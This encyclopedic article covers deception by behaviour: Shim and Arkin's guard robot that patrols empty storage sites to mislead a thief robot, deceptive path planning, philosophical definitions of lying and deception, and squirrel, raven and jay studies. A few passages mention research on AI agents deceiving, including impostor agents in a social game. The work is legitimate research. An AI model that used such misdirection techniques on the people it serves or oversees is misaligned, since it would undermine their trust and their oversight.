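# Misleading a Rival by Behaviour Alone: False Patrols, Feints and Deceptive Movement in Robots and AI Agents

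## What it means to mislead a rival by behaviour alone

Misdirection is a form of deception in which one agent causes another to look, go or search in the wrong place. An agent can do this with words, or without sending any message, by going somewhere it has no need to go, staying there longer than it has reason to, or leaving tracks that lead away from where it is. Squirrels, soldiers and rugby players mislead by behaviour alone, and roboticists have been building machines that do so for about fifteen years. The deceiver is the agent whose behaviour misleads, and the rival is the agent that watches and may be misled. Papers on the subject also call the rival the mark, the competitor, the observer or the adversary.

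Suppose that a guard robot looks after six storage sites, A to F. Site A holds six items, B holds four and C holds one. D, E and F are empty. A thief robot is after the items. It cannot see into a site from a distance and it gets no messages from anyone, so it has only the guard's movements to go on. (To say that such a robot "believes" something means only that its program holds an estimate and acts on it.)

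How much the guard's movements reveal depends on its routine. In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), Shim and Arkin, two roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave their guard a simple routine modelled on the way squirrels look after stored food. At a cache (a site with goods in it), the guard stays one second for every item. It then picks its next stop at random from the other sites, with odds in proportion to the number of items at each. Over a long run on the six sites above, this rule gives the following results.

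| Site | Items | Share of visits | Stay per visit | Share of waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 44% | 6 seconds | 60% |
| B | 4 | 41% | 4 seconds | 37% |
| C | 1 | 15% | 1 second | 3% |
| D, E, F | 0 | none | none | none |

A thief that only counts visits could tell the first three sites from the last three, but it would rate A and B about equal, because a guard that has just left A cannot pick A again. Dwell time (how long an agent stays at one site) separates them better. The thief in Shim and Arkin's robot test used dwell time alone and took any stay of more than three seconds as the sign of a cache. A thief like that would find A and B but miss C.

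The guard's route can reveal which site it is heading for before it arrives. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) models a watcher that expects agents to take short routes. For each possible destination, the watcher compares the shortest distance from the starting point with the shortest distance from the agent's current position. It considers the destination whose distance has shrunk the most to be the most likely.

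If the guard changes any of these habits, the thief's conclusion changes too. If the guard waits one second everywhere, the thief can't identify any site by the three-second rule, although it can still pick out A and B from the visit counts. If the guard parks at D for six seconds, D looks as full as A. If it sets out towards E and swerves to B near the end, the thief has the wrong destination until the swerve. D and E are then false targets, sites of no value that the deceiver treats as valuable. In false-target patrolling, the guard uses such sites systematically. Once the camera on Shim and Arkin's guard picked up the thief, the guard went only to empty sites, choosing among them with equal odds, until the thief was out of view.

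### Cues, signals and messages

On an honest patrol, the guard stays six seconds at A because A has six items. The thief learns something from the stay, but the stay isn't meant to inform the thief. A cue is behaviour that informs a watcher but wasn't shaped to do so. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, gives the example of an injured deer, whose limp shows a wolf that the deer is easy prey and brings the deer no benefit.

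A signal's function is to change what others do in a way that benefits the sender. Biologists usually add that the signal must have evolved for that effect, though Smaldino allows that one could broaden the definition to include signals that an animal learns or chooses. The broader definition is the useful one for robots. An implicit signal, in this sense, is behaviour that evolution, learning or a designer has put in place because it conveys information to a watcher.

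So a six-second stay at D is an implicit signal, and it looks the same on the thief's camera as the six-second stay at A, which is a cue. The false stay works only because the thief has some reason to connect long stays with goods. Smaldino describes a similar dependence in snakes. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes much like the venomous coral snake's, and the resemblance deters predators as long as coral snakes are common enough to make caution worthwhile.

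Explicit communication uses a shared code, such as words, data packets or agreed signs, in which one side encodes a meaning and the other decodes it. *Why language really is not a communication system* discusses this as the code model. The guard would be deceiving explicitly if it broadcast a message that the goods were at D. A false patrol uses no code, so the thief has to infer the meaning from its own assumptions about why guards stop where they do. The patrol doesn't use force either. Ramming the thief would also change where it goes, but *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* classes such pushes as coercion rather than signals. Whether a false patrol is a signal in the strict biological sense is disputed, but Arkin's papers treat it as communication.

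### A definition and its five steps

Arkin's laboratory uses Bond and Robinson's 1988 definition of deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin considered several others in *Acting Deceptively* (2011). One, from game theory, defines deception as choosing actions to manipulate beliefs and exploit the resulting errors, but they thought it a poor fit for the passive, unintended deception that biologists find everywhere. Bond and Robinson's definition covers both conscious and unconscious acts. This is convenient for robotics because an engineer can call a machine deceptive without first settling whether it intends anything. Because the communication only has to "tend" to benefit the communicator, a trick that fails on one occasion is still deception.

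Wagner and Arkin divide the definition into five steps. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, then the rival receives it and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the rival does next. Their example is a grasshopper that looks like rock and moss. Its biology produces the colouring, light carries it to a predator's eye, and the predator concludes that nothing edible is there and does not attack. The guard's false patrol follows the same steps.

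1. The guard detects the thief and selects a false communication, in this case a visit to D.
2. It transmits by driving to D and staying there for, say, five seconds.
3. The thief's camera receives the sight of a guard that has stopped at D. With a wall in the way, the deception would end here.
4. The thief interprets what it saw. Five seconds is over its threshold of three, so it marks D as a cache. A two-second stop would have led to no conclusion at all.
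5. The thief acts by going to D to steal. In Shim and Arkin's version it checks the contents, finds nothing and goes back to wandering.

The deception gains the guard only time, because the thief is still at large and the goods are still where they were. The usual measure of success is therefore time to discovery, or how long the rival takes to find the true site.

Steps three and four depend on the rival, and Wagner and Arkin's central thesis is that a deceiver has to know something about the one it deceives. They point out that colour camouflage does nothing against a robot that sees in infrared. The deceiver's observer model is its set of assumptions about how the rival forms beliefs from what it sees. This model need not be explicit, and the robot in the false patrol has very little of one. Shim and Arkin set the length of the false stops by trial, so the designers, rather than the robot,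 held most of the knowledge about the thief.

A false communication must also reach the rival before the rival acts. Wagner and Arkin illustrate this with a hiding robot that lays muddy tracks to the wrong place. The tracks are useless once the searcher has chosen where to look, and a visit to D is likewise useless if the thief is already on its way to A.

### Arkin's three cases

Arkin, in *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012), a short review of work for the US Navy, calls the patrol of empty sites a form of misdirection in which communication happens "implicitly through a behavioral change by the deceiver". The word "change" is important because the guard has an honest routine and departs from it only while there is someone to mislead.

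Arkin discusses the patrol alongside two other projects. One is about hiding from a pursuer. In Wagner and Arkin's version, a robot at a military base under attack hides in one of three corridors and lays a false trail to another. The trail gives false information about where the robot is, while the guard's visits and stops in the patrol give false information about where the goods are.

The remaining project, on feigning strength, started from birds that gather in a mob to harass a predator. A weak bird that joins the mob is bluffing, since it would be easy to catch if the predator attacked. In the simulations Arkin reports, bluffing was the best strategy when the extra birds brought the mob up to the minimum size that makes the predator leave. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest death rate, because the predator attacked and bluffers were easy prey. A predator that flees a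 mob has misjudged the mob's strength rather than where to search, so this is deception by behaviour but only loosely misdirection.

A later version of the list, in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, adds a fourth entry for deception that benefits the one deceived. This fits poorly with Bond and Robinson's definition, in which the deceiver benefits. Arkin is cautious about the whole line of work. The scenarios were simple one-shot encounters, and in the 2012 review he expects that sustaining a deception for longer would take a far more sophisticated model of the rival.

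### Hiding the true and showing the false

The guard could try to hide the true, by giving the thief no evidence that separates the real site from the others, or to show the false, by giving the thief evidence for the wrong site. Shim and Arkin mention an animal example of each. Chimpanzees that have found fruit do not walk straight to it, which keeps competitors from learning where it is. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and hops away from its nest, and the predator follows.

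Showing what is false and hiding what is true have long been called simulation and dissimulation. *In the Mind's Eye* (National Academies, 1991), a book on human performance, uses this distinction to discuss how people can deceive without explicitly lying. *Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) brings both ideas into robotics, where deception means communicating false information or hiding information altogether. In current route planners, the same two ideas appear as "exaggeration" and "ambiguity", the terms used in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026).

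Masters and Sardina define hiding the true and showing the false by the probabilities a watcher assigns to possible destinations. An agent hides the true when some other destination looks at least as probable as the real one, and shows the false when some other destination looks strictly more probable, so every case of showing is also a case of hiding. They measure showing by how much more probable the leading false destination looks than the real one, and hiding by Shannon entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread across destinations.

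Suppose A is the only full site of the six. A thief that gives each site a one-in-six chance of being full has an entropy of about 2.6 bits, the maximum, and a margin of zero. A thief that puts 75% on D and 5% on each of the others is less uncertain but more wrong, with an entropy of about 1.4 bits and a margin of 70 percentage points.

A thief with no evidence has to guess, and will sometimes guess right. In Wagner and Arkin's three corridors, a searcher that chooses at random finds the hider about 33% of the time. In the original scene, where three of the six sites are full, a blind guess finds goods half the time, whereas a thief that trusts a false stop at D finds nothing on its first try. Showing the false tends to require a greater sacrifice, though. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) observes that an agent often has to give up some genuine reward in the short term, and a guard parked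 at D is not checking on A. Showing the false is also riskier, because a thief that knows the guard visits only empty sites when watched can rule out D, E and F.

Real behaviour does not always fit neatly into either hiding or showing. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents that take in images and text play a game in which hidden impostors mix with an honest crew. They labelled the impostors' tricks using a scheme that Barton Whaley devised for military deception. An impostor that pretends to do the crew's chores falls under "repackaging", which Whaley classes as hiding, even though the impostor is showing the crew something false.

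### Camouflage, concealment and random movement

Painting site A the colour of the floor would also protect it, but this is camouflage and needs no behaviour from the guard. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) classes camouflage as passive deception, the kind that an entity cannot stop. For robots, *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) describes a taxonomy by Shim and Arkin that separates deception through physical traits from deception through active behaviour.

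The false patrol is active, since the guard can start and stop it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also distinguishes a triggered response from deception that depends on beliefs about the target, as when a poker player bluffs because of how a particular opponent is likely to react. Shim and Arkin's guard gives only a triggered response. In the robot test, the thief carried an orange ball, and the guard switched to its false patrol when it detected orange. It would presumably have done the same for an orange ball with no robot underneath.

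Plain concealment keeps the rival from seeing the evidence. If the guard fences off all six sites and stays behind the fence, the thief sees nothing, and Bond and Robinson's sequence stops before transmission. When the guard hides the true by behaviour, the thief can still watch. The guard might visit all six sites equally often and stay four seconds at each, so that the thief sees every stop but cannot tell the full sites from the empty ones.

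Random movement is easy to confuse with both aims. A guard that chooses among all six sites at random, and waits at each for a random time, also gives the thief no useful evidence, so in effect it hides which sites are full. But it does not favour any false target, and half of its stops are at full sites. The false patrol is random too, but it misleads the thief because it chooses only from the empty sites.

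Fang and colleagues' planner has separate settings for randomness and deception. Each candidate stretch of route has a cost C, which includes a weighted term for deception, and the planner picks a stretch with probability proportional to exp(−λC). A small λ makes the choice more random, whatever the costs. With the deception weight at zero and λ close to zero, the agent wanders. Raising both makes it bend its route towards the false goal almost every time.

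## Whether misleading actions count as signals and as deception

Under Bond and Robinson's definition, a false patrol is both a communication and a deception, but philosophers have reasons to doubt each label. Most of the philosophers' examples concern people, but many involve actions without words, such as planting a handkerchief, packing a suitcase or leaving footprints in the mud.

### Planted evidence and open signals

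The standard argument against counting planted evidence as a message comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose paper *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two senses of the verb "mean". Spots that mean measles have natural meaning. They are a symptom, so nobody can add "but he hasn't got measles" without contradiction. Three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full have nonnatural meaning, as words do. A passenger can sensibly add that the conductor has made a mistake, because the rings mean whatever conductors mean by them.

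To mean something nonnaturally, a person has to do more than try to cause a belief. Suppose someone leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect B. The detective may suspect B as a result, but the planter hasn't told the detective anything. Intending the audience to notice the intention isn't enough either. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and presumably wants her to see that he wants this, but she believes it only because she sees the head.

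Grice bases his solution on a comparison between a photograph and a drawing. If Mr X sees a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with his wife, he will draw the same conclusion whether someone showed it to him or left it in his room by accident. A drawing of the same scene should persuade him only if he thinks the artist is trying to inform him, since otherwise it could be a doodle. Grice concludes that to mean something is to intend to produce a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention".

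The false patrol is like the handkerchief, because both fail if the target recognises the intention behind them. The drawing works only if Mr X recognises the artist's intention, and with the photograph it makes little difference whether he does. But a detective who realises that someone planted the handkerchief will stop suspecting B, and a thief that works out why the guard is parked at D will cross D off its list. By Grice's test, the guard means nothing by its stop. The stop imitates a natural sign of goods but isn't one, because there are no goods at D.

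In another of Grice's examples, he gets a greedy visitor to leave by throwing a pound note out of the window. Unlike pointing at the door, throwing the note is not a message, because the visitor doesn't need to recognise any purpose in order to run after the money. It isn't deception either, since the money is really there. Similarly, a guard that dropped a real item at D to draw the thief away would be bribing the thief, not sending a message or deceiving it.

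Grice was defining what it is to mean something, which is narrower than communication. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Luca Tummolini use a broader idea, called behavioural implicit communication. An agent communicates in this way when it performs an ordinary practical action partly so that someone will see it and draw a conclusion. It adds no special gesture and uses no code, and the watcher need not realise that the action was meant to be seen. For example, a host who starts to clear the table late in the evening communicates with her guests if she does it partly so that they will notice the time. If she only wants the plates, she hasn't communicated anything, even if her guests conclude that it is time to leave.

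Section one drew much the same distinction between a cue and an implicit signal. The false stop counts as an implicit signal, though an odd one, because the guard has no practical job to do at D. So the false patrol is communication in the broad sense but not in Grice's. This is partly a dispute about a word, but the two kinds of communication call for different defences. Someone who doubts a message has to ask whether the sender is honest, while a thief that doubts a false patrol has to ask whether the guard's stops are what they look like, which it can check by looking inside D.

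### Why a false patrol is not a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying, in which a person makes a statement to someone else, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. A statement requires conventional signs. The word "WOMEN" on a restroom door is a conventional sign, while women walking in and out are a natural one. Someone who fakes a limp or wears a wig therefore isn't lying, and neither is a guard that parks at an empty site.

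Behaviour can amount to a lie where a convention gives it a meaning. The encyclopedia cites Eric Meza, a prospective juror in California who stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. On this view, raising an arm at D would also be a lie if guards customarily raised an arm at full sites and the thief knew the custom. However, the traditional definition of lying requires the liar to address someone it believes to be a person, and a thief robot is not a person. Some philosophers reject that restriction. The victim of deception only needs to be capable of having beliefs.

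The best-known example of deceiving by action alone comes from Immanuel Kant's lectures on ethics, in which a man packs his bag as if for a trip. In one encyclopedia's version, he does it to catch a thief. Onlookers conclude that he is leaving, as he wants them to, but he has not told them so. Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, argues that Kant's mature account of lying does not depend on deception. In that account, a liar declares a thought that he does not have, so the man with the bag has not lied, because he has declared nothing.

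Kant based the lectures on another philosopher's textbooks, so they are weak evidence of his own opinions, as Mahon (2003) points out in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*. Kant also changed his mind about lying. Proops and Sorensen show in *De-stigmatizing the Exegetical Attribution of Lies* that for most of his career he counted a statement as a lie only if the speaker intended to deceive. On that view, a victim whom a robber has by the throat is not lying if he gives a false answer that both of them know cannot fool the robber. By 1797 Kant had dropped the requirement. The packed bag is not a lie under either view, because it is not a declaration.

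An example in *Lying, Deception and Kant* comes even closer to the robot cases. An innocent woman running from a murderer reaches a crossroads. She drops her handkerchief and leaves footprints on the road to the left, then goes right, taking care to leave no prints. Most people think she has done nothing wrong. The paper uses the example to argue that Kant's ethics cannot explain why lying should differ morally from deceiving. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article is a standard reference on the subject, proposed an explanation, which is that lying, unlike other deception, is "essentially a breach of faith". A liar invites someone to trust him and then betrays that trust. Neither the woman nor the guard has invited the trust of the person they deceive.

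A few writers would still call the false patrol a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2004 definition by Smith, which counts behaviour as lying if its function is to give others false information or to keep the truth from them. The usual objection is that such wide definitions erase the difference between lying and deceiving. This objection seems right, but it applies only to Smith's use of the word "lying". As a definition of deception, Smith's wording has an advantage for robots and animals, because it depends on the function of the behaviour rather than on anyone's intentions.

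### Whether the rival must end up believing something false

The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Under this definition the attempt must succeed, so if a thief never notices a guard's false stop, the guard has only tried to deceive. Bond and Robinson's definition also covers failed attempts.

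Chisholm and Feehan thought the traditional definition left out several ways of deceiving. They distinguished four ways a deceiver can affect someone's beliefs, and each has a counterpart in the storage sites.

| Effect on the thief | What the guard might do |
|---|---|
| It gains a false belief | Park at D until the thief marks D as a cache |
| It keeps a false belief that it would have lost | Go on stopping at D after the thief has begun to doubt it |
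| It loses a true belief | Shorten its stays at A until the thief takes A off its list |
| It never gains a true belief | Wait equally long at all six sites from the start |

They added that a deceiver can achieve any of these by omission, for example by not correcting a thief's mistaken belief. The top half of the table, which they called positive deception, roughly matches showing the false, and the bottom half, negative deception, matches hiding the true. Other philosophers deny that negative deception is deception. If someone hides the newspaper section that reports an earthquake, a reader who has never heard of the earthquake is ignorant of it rather than mistaken. If these philosophers are right, a guard that only hides the true is concealing the goods without deceiving anyone.

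A randomised patrol is hard to place on either view. Suppose the guard chooses among all six sites with equal odds and waits between one and six whole seconds at each stop, also with equal odds. A thief that compares averages over a long watch ends up with no false belief, so this is at most negative deception. A thief using Shim and Arkin's three-second rule would mark D as a cache after any stop there of four seconds or more, and about half of the guard's stops at D would last that long. The guard's movements would then have caused a false belief, even though the guard never favoured D.

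Poker raises a different problem. Suppose a player has a strong hand half of the time. She bets the size of the pot with all her strong hands and with half of her weak ones. An opponent who knows this habit can work out that one bet in three is a bluff. If he calls, he risks one pot to win two, and on average he breaks even:

1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0

He does no better by folding. If he folds to a bluff, she wins the pot, yet it's hard to identify any false belief he held. He thought there was a one-in-three chance that she was bluffing, which was the correct estimate given his evidence.

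This can still be called deception under a looser test, which is whether the behaviour lowered the probability that the rival gave to the truth. The opponent thought a weak hand was 50% likely before the bet and 33% likely after it. The hand was weak, so the bet misled him on this occasion, even though his estimates are accurate over many hands. The looser test also suits robots better than one based on belief, since a program of the kind Masters and Sardina describe holds a probability for every destination.

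Some definitions of deception also require the deceiver to cause the false belief by producing evidence. In a philosopher's example from the encyclopedia, Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain. Under these definitions, Andrew has not deceived Ben, though he would have if Ben had been convinced by reading a book Andrew wrote about vampires. The same condition would separate a guard that parks at D from one that breaks into the thief's software and writes "full" beside D on its map.

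### Who has to gain, and who has to intend it

None of the philosophers' definitions of deception in the encyclopedia requires the deceiver to benefit. If a second thief empties A while the guard is fooling the first at D, the guard doesn't benefit, but the first thief has still been deceived. Bond and Robinson's wording, "tends to benefit", allows for such cases.

The benefit condition is more useful for excluding accidents. In the encyclopedia's example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan, who held that deception can be unintentional, would say that Steffi has deceived Paul. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* likewise treats "actions which convey a false impression" as deception and allows that some of it is inadvertent. Many philosophers find this too broad because they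 hold that deceiving has to be intentional. They use "mislead" as the wider term for causing a false belief, whether on purpose or by accident. Bond and Robinson's definition excludes Steffi without considering her intentions, because confusing the two Lewises does not tend to benefit her.

With a robot, it is less clear who is supposed to benefit. Shim and Arkin's robot guard gains nothing from keeping its six items, although the owner of the items does. Engineers avoid the question by choosing a measure such as time to discovery and treating an increase as the benefit.

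Requiring an intention causes more trouble, because the guard's rule contains nothing about what the thief believes. The guard switches to empty sites when it detects orange. If deception requires an intention, only Shim and Arkin could have had it, and the robot is their tool, like a planted handkerchief. That is a reasonable description of a machine with a handwritten rule, but it doesn't fit animals or robots that evolved a trick nobody chose.

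"Intend" is also ambiguous. A deceiver might want its rival to believe something false, or only want the rival to be somewhere else. The traditional definition requires an intention to create a false belief, but an animal could successfully move its rival elsewhere without understanding that other animals have beliefs.

### Squirrels that bury nothing

Michael Steele, a biologist at Wilkes University in Pennsylvania, came across false burying in the early 1980s, when he sent students to dig up seeds they thought they had seen squirrels bury and the students could not find some of them. *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) describes how an eastern grey squirrel would hold a nut in its teeth, dig a hole and vigorously fill it in without letting go of the nut, sometimes several times before burying the nut for real.

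Steele later had people try to find acorns they had watched squirrels bury. When a squirrel had also dug false holes, they found the acorn only one time in ten, and when they did, it took them more than twice as long as with a simple burial. Newman gives no success rate for simple burials to compare with this, but Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels*, which covers the same research, reports that false holes did lower the chance of discovery. People search for buried nuts by sight, whereas squirrels can also smell them, so the trick may work less well on rival squirrels.

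The study ran 500 observational trials at sites in Connecticut and Pennsylvania, and in some of them people dug up the nuts to imitate theft. The squirrels then tended to switch to false burying, to hide nuts out of view or in awkward places, or to eat them on the spot. This is better evidence of deception than the searchers' failures, because it connects the behaviour to the threat of theft. Grey squirrels also space their nuts further apart and turn their backs when other squirrels are watching, but not when the onlookers are birds of the crow family.

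All of this concerns burial, but the robot literature borrows a behaviour that squirrels show afterwards. *Squirrel Deception* (Maner, 2016) reproduces a passage saying that tree squirrels patrol their stores after hoarding and, when possible competitors are nearby, "visit several empty cache locations". Digging a false hole creates a false target, whereas a squirrel visiting an empty site acts as though an existing site were worth checking. Both could mislead a watcher for the same reason, but Steele's numbers are about digging and don't measure how well false visits work, for squirrels or for robots.

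Squirrels that cover empty holes may not be trying to deceive. They might dig a hole, find the soil unsuitable and cover the hole again. This could explain the Pennsylvania squirrels, which mostly covered their empty holes before the real burial. It does not explain why theft leads to more false burying, or why the squirrels that Sylvia Halkin studied in Connecticut usually buried the nut first and then pulled leaves or soil over a second spot, often without digging there. Learning is a stronger alternative explanation. A squirrel that loses nuts after plain burials and keeps them after elaborate ones could pick up the habit without any idea of what a thief thinks. Halkin left open whether squirrels learn the behaviour by trial and error, copy it from other squirrels or inherit it.

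### Ravens and chimpanzees that lead rivals away

Ravens are a harder case for the sceptic because they adjust to particular rivals. They also have much to gain from controlling what others see. Bugnyar and Kotrschal (2002), in *Observational learning and the raiding of food caches in ravens, Corvus corax*, found that captive ravens had to watch another bird cache food to locate and raid its stores.

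Bugnyar and Kotrschal (2004), in *Leading a conspecific away from food in ravens (Corvus corax)?*, described a raven that appeared to exploit a rival's attention. Four birds searched for food in clusters of boxes with coloured markings. A low-ranking male found most of the food, but the dominant male kept driving him off the boxes he had opened. When the low-ranking male was losing a lot of food this way, he began opening boxes in clusters that held none. The dominant male often followed, which gave the low-ranking male a head start on the full boxes. Eventually the dominant male learned not to follow him to the empty clusters and started searching for food himself.

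This behaviour is very similar to false-target patrolling, since both involve visiting worthless sites to gain time. But the evidence comes from a single pair of birds, and the low-ranking male had many chances to learn the behaviour through reward. If each visit to the empty boxes was followed by a few undisturbed mouthfuls, he would have kept visiting them regardless of what he understood about the dominant male.

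Emil Menzel had reported something similar in chimpanzees in 1974. He showed one young chimpanzee where he had hidden food in a one-acre field and then let the whole group out. A female named Belle at first led the others to the food, but a dominant male named Rock kept taking it from her. She became reluctant to uncover food while he was close, and sometimes led the group the wrong way and doubled back while Rock was searching. Rock began to wander off as if he had lost interest, then turn round just as she was about to reach the food. This sequence could have come from each animal working out what the other thought, or from each changing its behaviour until it got the food.

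### Habit, stress and by-products

Researchers can't separate these possibilities using stories about individual animals, so they use controlled comparisons. Most of this work is on jays and other members of the crow family, and it tests whether what look like precautions against theft really are. A bird might store food far from a rival because it likes the far corner or dislikes being near other birds, in which case the food would be safer only as a by-product.

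Legg, Ostojić and Clayton (2016), in *Caching at a distance*, tested both explanations on seven Eurasian jays. Each jay had 50 peanut halves and two trays of sand to hide them in. One tray stood next to the compartment of a dominant jay, which could watch through wire mesh, and the other stood two compartments further away. When the dominant bird was watching, the jays hid a median of four peanuts in the far tray and none in the near one. When they were alone, they hid a median of seven in the far tray and three in the near one, a split no different from chance, so they had no fixed preference for the far tray.

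The jays could still have been avoiding the dominant bird. They spent more of their time in the far compartment when it was watching, and they may have hidden food there because they were staying there, or stayed there because they wanted to hide food there. Legg and colleagues therefore ran the test again with powdered peanuts, which a jay can eat but cannot store. With nothing to store, the jays did not keep their distance from the dominant bird. They took a median of 20% of their food from the far bowl when it was watching and 38% in private, a difference well within chance.

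Each jay had only one caching session with a watcher and one without, which also limited what the birds could learn during the experiment. The design could not rule out habits they had learned beforehand.

Stress is the other simple explanation, and researchers have proposed it mainly for birds that move food after a rival has seen them hide it. The rival's presence may upset the bird and so make it cache more. Thom and Clayton tested this with western scrub-jays in 2013 and concluded that stress could not account for the behaviour. Evidence from ravens also counts against explanations of this sort. A raven about to rob a cache first searches in the wrong places if the dominant bird beside it stored the food, but goes straight to the cache if that bird did not. A raven that was merely nervous around dominant birds would behave the same way in both cases.

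These replies support the view that the behaviour protects food, or helps a thief reach it, by affecting what a rival does. They do not show what, if anything, the bird intends its rival to believe. A jay that follows an inherited rule such as "hide food far from any watcher" would also have passed Legg and colleagues' tests.

### A definition that does not depend on intention

Since experiments can establish what behaviour is for more readily than what an animal intends, Smith's reference to function is the part of these definitions that transfers best to machines. It needs the evidence condition added, to exclude tampering with the rival's software, and the looser test of belief in place of the traditional one. The result is that a deceiver's behaviour deceives a rival when three conditions hold:

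- The rival draws evidence from the behaviour.
- The evidence makes the truth look less probable to the rival than it otherwise would.
- The deceiver behaves in this way because of that effect, whether evolution, learning or a programmer is responsible.

Shim and Arkin's guard counts as deceptive whenever its stop at D raises the thief's estimate for D at the expense of A, because they gave it the rule for that purpose. A poker bluff also counts as deception, even against an opponent who knows the odds. Steffi's remark about Lewis does not, because the confusion it would cause was not her reason for making it. A randomised patrol counts if someone chose it to keep thieves from learning where the goods are. If the guard wanders because of a fault in its route planner, the thief has not been deceived, though it may end up just as ignorant.

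Anyone who thinks that ignorance is different from deception can tighten the second condition to require that some false site look more probable than the true one. This is Masters and Sardina's test for "showing the false". Under it, the randomised patrol would not count as deception against a thief that compares averages.

The third condition concerns why the behaviour exists, so the deceiver need not be clever about when to use it. A guard that runs its false patrol in response to an orange ball with no thief underneath wastes time, but its rule still has the function of misleading thieves. The designers' notes will usually show what a rule in a handwritten program is for. To find out what a learned habit is for, an investigator would have to test it roughly as Legg and colleagues tested the jays, by taking the watcher away, then bringing it back when there is nothing to steal, and seeing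 whether the habit persists.

Because the definition leaves out intention, it groups the guard and its orange-ball rule with a person who packs a suitcase to fool a burglar. This is a problem for ethics, since only the person can be held responsible for what he did. Blame for the guard's behaviour would have to fall on whoever built it or sent it out, which is a separate question from whether the thief was deceived.

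## False-target patrolling and how long it delays discovery

In simulation, false patrols delayed a thief by an average of 2.7 minutes, or about 35%, according to Shim and Arkin's *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012). Their 2014 paper reports the same simulation results and adds trials with two physical robots, in which the delay was roughly one minute. Both figures come from one guard program and one thief program, so they depend on how those two programs work.

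### How the guard stores and checks its goods

Shim and Arkin wrote the programs in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for specifying robot missions. A MissionLab program consists of states, such as "wander" or "go to this location", and triggers that move the robot from one state to another. The guard's program has states for storing goods, for an honest patrol and for a false one.

To store goods, the guard wanders until its camera detects yellow, the colour of the items. It picks up the item and chooses a storage site at random, using probabilities the programmer set in advance, so a site with a probability of 0.5 receives about half of the goods. The guard drops the item there and looks for another. It stops storing once any site holds enough, so at least one site is well stocked when the patrol begins.

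On an honest patrol, if the guard is at site i, the probability that it goes to site j next is:

P(i to j) = items at j ÷ items at all sites other than i

The sum leaves out site i because the guard never picks the site it is already at. (The formula in the 2014 paper has a misprint and leaves out j instead. Shim and Arkin corrected the same mistake in the 2012 paper that September.)

Suppose site 1 holds ten items and sites 2 and 3 hold one each. When the guard is at site 2, site 1 holds ten of the eleven items elsewhere, so the guard goes there with probability 10/11, or about 0.91, and to site 3 with probability 1/11. From site 1, it goes to site 2 or site 3 with equal probability. At the start of the patrol, the guard isn't at any site, so all twelve items count and it goes to site 1 with probability 10/12. To make each choice, the guard draws a random number between 0 and 1. At site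 2, a number below 0.91 sends it to site 1 and a higher number sends it to site 3. The misprinted formula would give 10/2, or 5, for the move from site 2 to site 1, which is not a valid probability.

Over a long patrol, the guard's share of visits to site i is proportional to w_i(W − w_i), where w_i is the number of items at site i and W is the total. The guard moves from i to j with probability w_j/(W − w_i), so traffic from i to j is proportional to w_i × w_j. Traffic from j to i is the same, so the shares stay constant. For caches of 10, 1 and 1, the products w_i(W − w_i) are 20, 11 and 11. Site 1 holds 83% of the items but gets only 48% of the visits, because the guard has to leave after each one.

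The length of the stays makes up for this. At one second per item, each visit to site 1 lasts ten seconds and a visit to any other site lasts one. The guard therefore spends 200 of every 222 seconds of waiting, or 90%, at site 1. A thief that comes across the guard while it is waiting will find it at the biggest cache nine times out of ten.

### The switch to empty sites and back

When the guard sees the thief, it switches to patrolling the empty sites. If there are three, each has a one-in-three chance of being the first stop, and after that the guard picks with equal odds between the two it is not at. The equal odds are a stopgap, because Shim and Arkin's laboratory had no data on how squirrels choose among empty sites. The laboratory had based an earlier model of wolves hunting in packs on observations of real wolves.

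The guard also needs a rule for how long to wait at an empty site, since one second per item would give zero. The 2012 paper bases the length of the stop on the "inverted probabilities of true patrol" but does not explain how to convert a probability into seconds. In the 2014 paper, the programmer sets the length by trial. Neither paper gives the figure used, which is a serious omission because a stop shorter than the thief's threshold would not mislead the thief.

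The guard goes back to its honest patrol once it can no longer see the thief, even if the thief can still see the guard. A thief that can watch from beyond the range of the guard's camera will therefore see an honest patrol. Squirrels also move their food if a thief has got to it, but the robot doesn't.

### What the thief does

The thief wanders until it detects the guard, then judges each site by comparing how long the guard stops there with a threshold that the programmer sets by hand. The simulated thief stays at a suspected cache until it has finished stealing, which takes longer when there are more items. The physical robot checks the site's contents by colour and sends an alert if it finds goods.

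As IEEE Spectrum noted in its report on the work, the thief's only information is that the guard tends to visit caches. It keeps no record of the sites it has already found empty, so D can fool it twice. It also can't find goods unaided, because it only goes to places where it has seen the guard stop.

### The delay in simulation

Shim and Arkin placed three full sites and three empty ones on the simulated map and scattered the items at random. They ran the simulation 30 times with a guard that made false patrols and 30 times with one that never did. In each run, they measured how long the thief took to find a full site and begin stealing.

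| | With false patrol | Honest patrol only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 30 |
| Mean time to discovery | 10.4 minutes | 7.69 minutes |
| Standard deviation | 3.04 minutes | 2.91 minutes |

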